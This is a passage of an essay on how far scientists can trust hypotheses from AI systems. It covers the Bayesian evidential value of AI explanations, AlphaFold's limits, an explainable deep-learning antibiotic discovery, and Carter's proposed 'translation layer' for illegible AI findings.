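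Sometimes no experiment is possible. Palaeontologists cannot rerun a mass extinction, but a hypothesis about its cause may predict traces in rocks that nobody has examined yet, and finding them would be independent evidence. Forecasts are harder to support in this way. Beisbart gives the example of a simulation implying that a certain level of emissions would raise sea level by about 0.44 metres. People have to decide how to act before they can observe the result, so their confidence depends largely on the physics in the simulation. If a neural network trained only on past records produced the same figure, its output would be the main reason to believe the claim, and the future climate might differ from anything in its training data. Duede agrees that opacity matters in this situation.

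He puts protein folding in the same category, because biologists treat a predicted structure as a finding in its own right. He says that a good score on test data usually falls short of what most disciplines require. This seems too strict for AlphaFold, whose results in blind tests are a good reason to rely on a predicted structure for a protein similar to those in the tests, at least until someone measures the structure. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) adds that AlphaFold's developers gave theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions before validating it on a large scale. It concludes that discovery and justification are often intertwined, so scientists cannot always assign a model to just one of them.

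However, a good record covers only familiar cases. The physicist Sara Imari Walker notes in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth. Meteorites contain hundreds of others, and nobody has the data to train a model on proteins made from them. For those proteins, little evidence supports the link between model and phenomenon, in Emily Sullivan's sense.

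### When a good explanation is evidence

Scientists who cannot run a test immediately may still have an explanation from the AI system of why its hypothesis should be true. Bayes' rule shows how much this should affect their belief. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

Suppose that a scientist initially gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true. If true hypotheses get a convincing explanation 80% of the time and false ones get one 20% of the time, a convincing explanation raises the probability to

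(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The table compares this with two other kinds of evidence, each starting from 10%. All the figures are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance of getting it if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanation, harder to give for false hypotheses | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Convincing explanation from a system that can explain anything | 80% | 80% | 10% |
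| Positive result from an experiment | 80% | 5% | 64% |

An explanation is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that a false hypothesis would have been harder to explain. A language model may be able to defend a claim and its opposite equally well, in which case its explanation should not change anyone's mind about the claim. The explanation can still help people work out what the hypothesis implies and how to test it.

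Real explanations may be closer to the second row than to the first. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read a one-sided argument for an answer accepted it 74.0% of the time when it was right and 58.0% of the time when it was wrong. If experts were no better at judging scientific hypotheses, an expert's being convinced by an argument would raise the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to only about 12%. Experts may well do better than the participants, who usually could not solve the problems themselves.

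*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* suggests using teams of AI models with different designs and training, so that one may notice a reason for doubt that another missed. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and two models each give convincing explanations for 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. If the models make mistakes independently and both explain the hypothesis convincingly, its probability rises to 64%. If the second model always makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability rises only to 31%. Models trained on much of the same text are likely to share many mistakes.

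Trust in a hypothesis should also depend on how likely it was to be true before any evidence came in. An AI system that proposes thousands of hypotheses may be right about far fewer than 10% of them. If only 1% are true, a convincing explanation of the better kind raises the probability to about 4%, and a positive experiment raises it to about 14%, so a scientist should want a second experiment before accepting the hypothesis.

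### What explanations added to a search for antibiotics

Weak evidence can still help scientists choose what to test. If 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, keeping only those with a convincing explanation of the better kind leaves 26 on average, 8 of them true. A random 26 would include only two or three true ones. Interpretability methods can help in the same way, by showing what a model's suggestions depend on.

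The best-known example is a search for antibiotics by Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a summary of the work by Felix Wong and James Collins, describes the main steps:

1. The researchers tested 39,312 compounds to see whether they stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether they killed three types of human cell.
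2. They trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, to predict both effects.
3. They used the networks to score 12,076,365 other compounds and kept 3,646, about one in 3,300. These had high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, differed from known antibiotics and had properties suitable for a drug.
4. For 380 of these compounds, they searched for a "rationale", meaning a part of the molecule that accounts for much of its score. The search repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and scores what remains.

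Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. The active ones belonged disproportionately to the structural classes that the rationales had identified, which is some evidence that the rationales helped. The researchers then focused on one rationale shared by two compounds. Both were effective against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and one reduced skin and deep thigh MRSA infections in mice.

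From a score alone, chemists would have learned that each of the two compounds was promising. The rationale also showed them which part the compounds had in common, so they could treat the two as part of a class and look for other members. Mengaldo hopes for this kind of result when he proposes comparing the data a model relies on with what experts already believe. The case also fits Duede's argument, because the evidence that the compounds work comes from tests in bacteria and mice, and would be just as good if the rationales had misdescribed the networks.

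It is less certain how much the explanations improved the search. Lynn Silver, an outside expert quoted in Nature, says the system may well improve the odds of finding new classes compared with random screening. That is a modest claim, because random screening does not use the results of earlier tests.

The rationales did not explain why the compounds kill bacteria. The networks learned from chemical structures alone, and Wong and Collins describe them as "mechanism agnostic". Laboratory work suggested that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that they do this selectively in Gram-positive bacteria, one of the two main groups, without substantially damaging human membranes.

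This difference matters for predicting where a result will hold. The rationale suggests which other compounds might work against *S. aureus*. The mechanism is a better guide to which other bacteria the compounds might kill and what could make them fail. Wong and Collins say that researchers still need to predict activity against several pathogens and under different conditions, such as when blood serum proteins are present.

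Explanations can also expose shortcuts. Suppose most of the active compounds in the training data were relatives of penicillin. A network could then do well on similar test data by recognising penicillin's characteristic ring, and its accuracy would not reveal this. If the network's rationale consisted of the ring, chemists looking for a new class of antibiotics would see that the network was no use to them.

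### What makes scientists act on an AI hypothesis

The review *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (2025) says that a lack of transparency reduces trust in AI-driven hypotheses, especially in healthcare and public policy, and makes it hard for experts to evaluate and refine them. This is plausible, but the review presents it as a general observation, without survey results. It also treats more trust as a benefit, which is true only if the hypotheses deserve it.

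The large 2026 study by Bao and colleagues suggests that familiarity matters too, since scientists were more willing to adopt AI-generated hypotheses that resembled their own. But the scientists were only reporting what they would do, and saying yes on a questionnaire takes much less effort than running an experiment. Ting and colleagues cite research finding that reviewers may give lower ratings, in certain respects, to papers and proposals with extensive AI-generated content. They take this as a sign that reviewers look for genuine insight, but acknowledge other interpretations. For example, reviewers may simply dislike work they believe a machine produced.

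A more direct experiment would give scientists the same hypotheses with and without explanations, and record which ones they spent laboratory time on. It should include false hypotheses, because explanations that made scientists test more hypotheses, true and false alike, would not have helped them choose.

### Carter's translation layer

Even a well-tested AI hypothesis could be hard to use if people cannot understand what it claims. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter is more concerned with understanding what AI models produce than with seeing inside them. He thinks AI scientists will have no intrinsic reason to use human concepts, and that some loss of legibility may be inevitable if they are to make breakthroughs. The main danger, in his view, is that useful discoveries will be lost in a mass of AI-generated output that no human institution can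 process.

Carter, who does not want to slow AI research down, proposes new forums where people can store and question AI-generated findings, because preprint servers and databases such as UniProt, which covers proteins, were not built for the scale and speed of AI research. He also wants AI systems designed to explain findings rather than make them, so that researchers can evaluate the findings and decide which to study further. The forums and these systems would together form a "translation layer" between human and AI science. He also thinks researchers should study how communities of AI scientists develop, to see where their science differs from ours.

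Carter's argument that discovery may require giving up legibility relies mainly on chess. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, but after AlphaZero a human partner added nothing. Carter also cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that AI systems which exploit computing power have repeatedly outperformed those built around human knowledge. This is a good reason to let a system search in its own way, but a weaker reason to expect results that people cannot understand, since someone can translate a result after the search. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seem to have learned something from them, although nobody had put the ideas into words. However, OpenAI's experiment with provers and verifiers supports Carter, because the model lost some accuracy when it had to write solutions that were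 easy to check.

Walker would not count an illegible discovery as scientific knowledge. She argues that science consists of descriptions that people can share, check and build on, so an idea that exists in only one mind is not yet part of it. She also cites the physicist David Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that a computational system can. But that claim is only about what is possible in principle, and a discovery that takes a lifetime to understand would remain unshared in practice.

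Carter overstates his case when he writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". One of his examples is metformin, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works. He points out that metformin emerged from a long series of human experiments, but an AI-designed drug could go through trials too. To approve it, a regulator would need to know what the compound is, how to make it and what happened to the patients who took it. By contrast, scientists could do little with an AI-generated theory of how cells age until they understood it.

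A system that translates findings could also be so fluent that it makes false findings sound as convincing as true ones. Its translations would then not help scientists decide which findings to pursue. Its developers could test for this by having it translate a mixture of confirmed and refuted findings, without saying which were which, and asking scientists to tell them apart. If the scientists could not, the translations might still help them understand what a finding claims, but they would need other evidence to decide whether to believe it.
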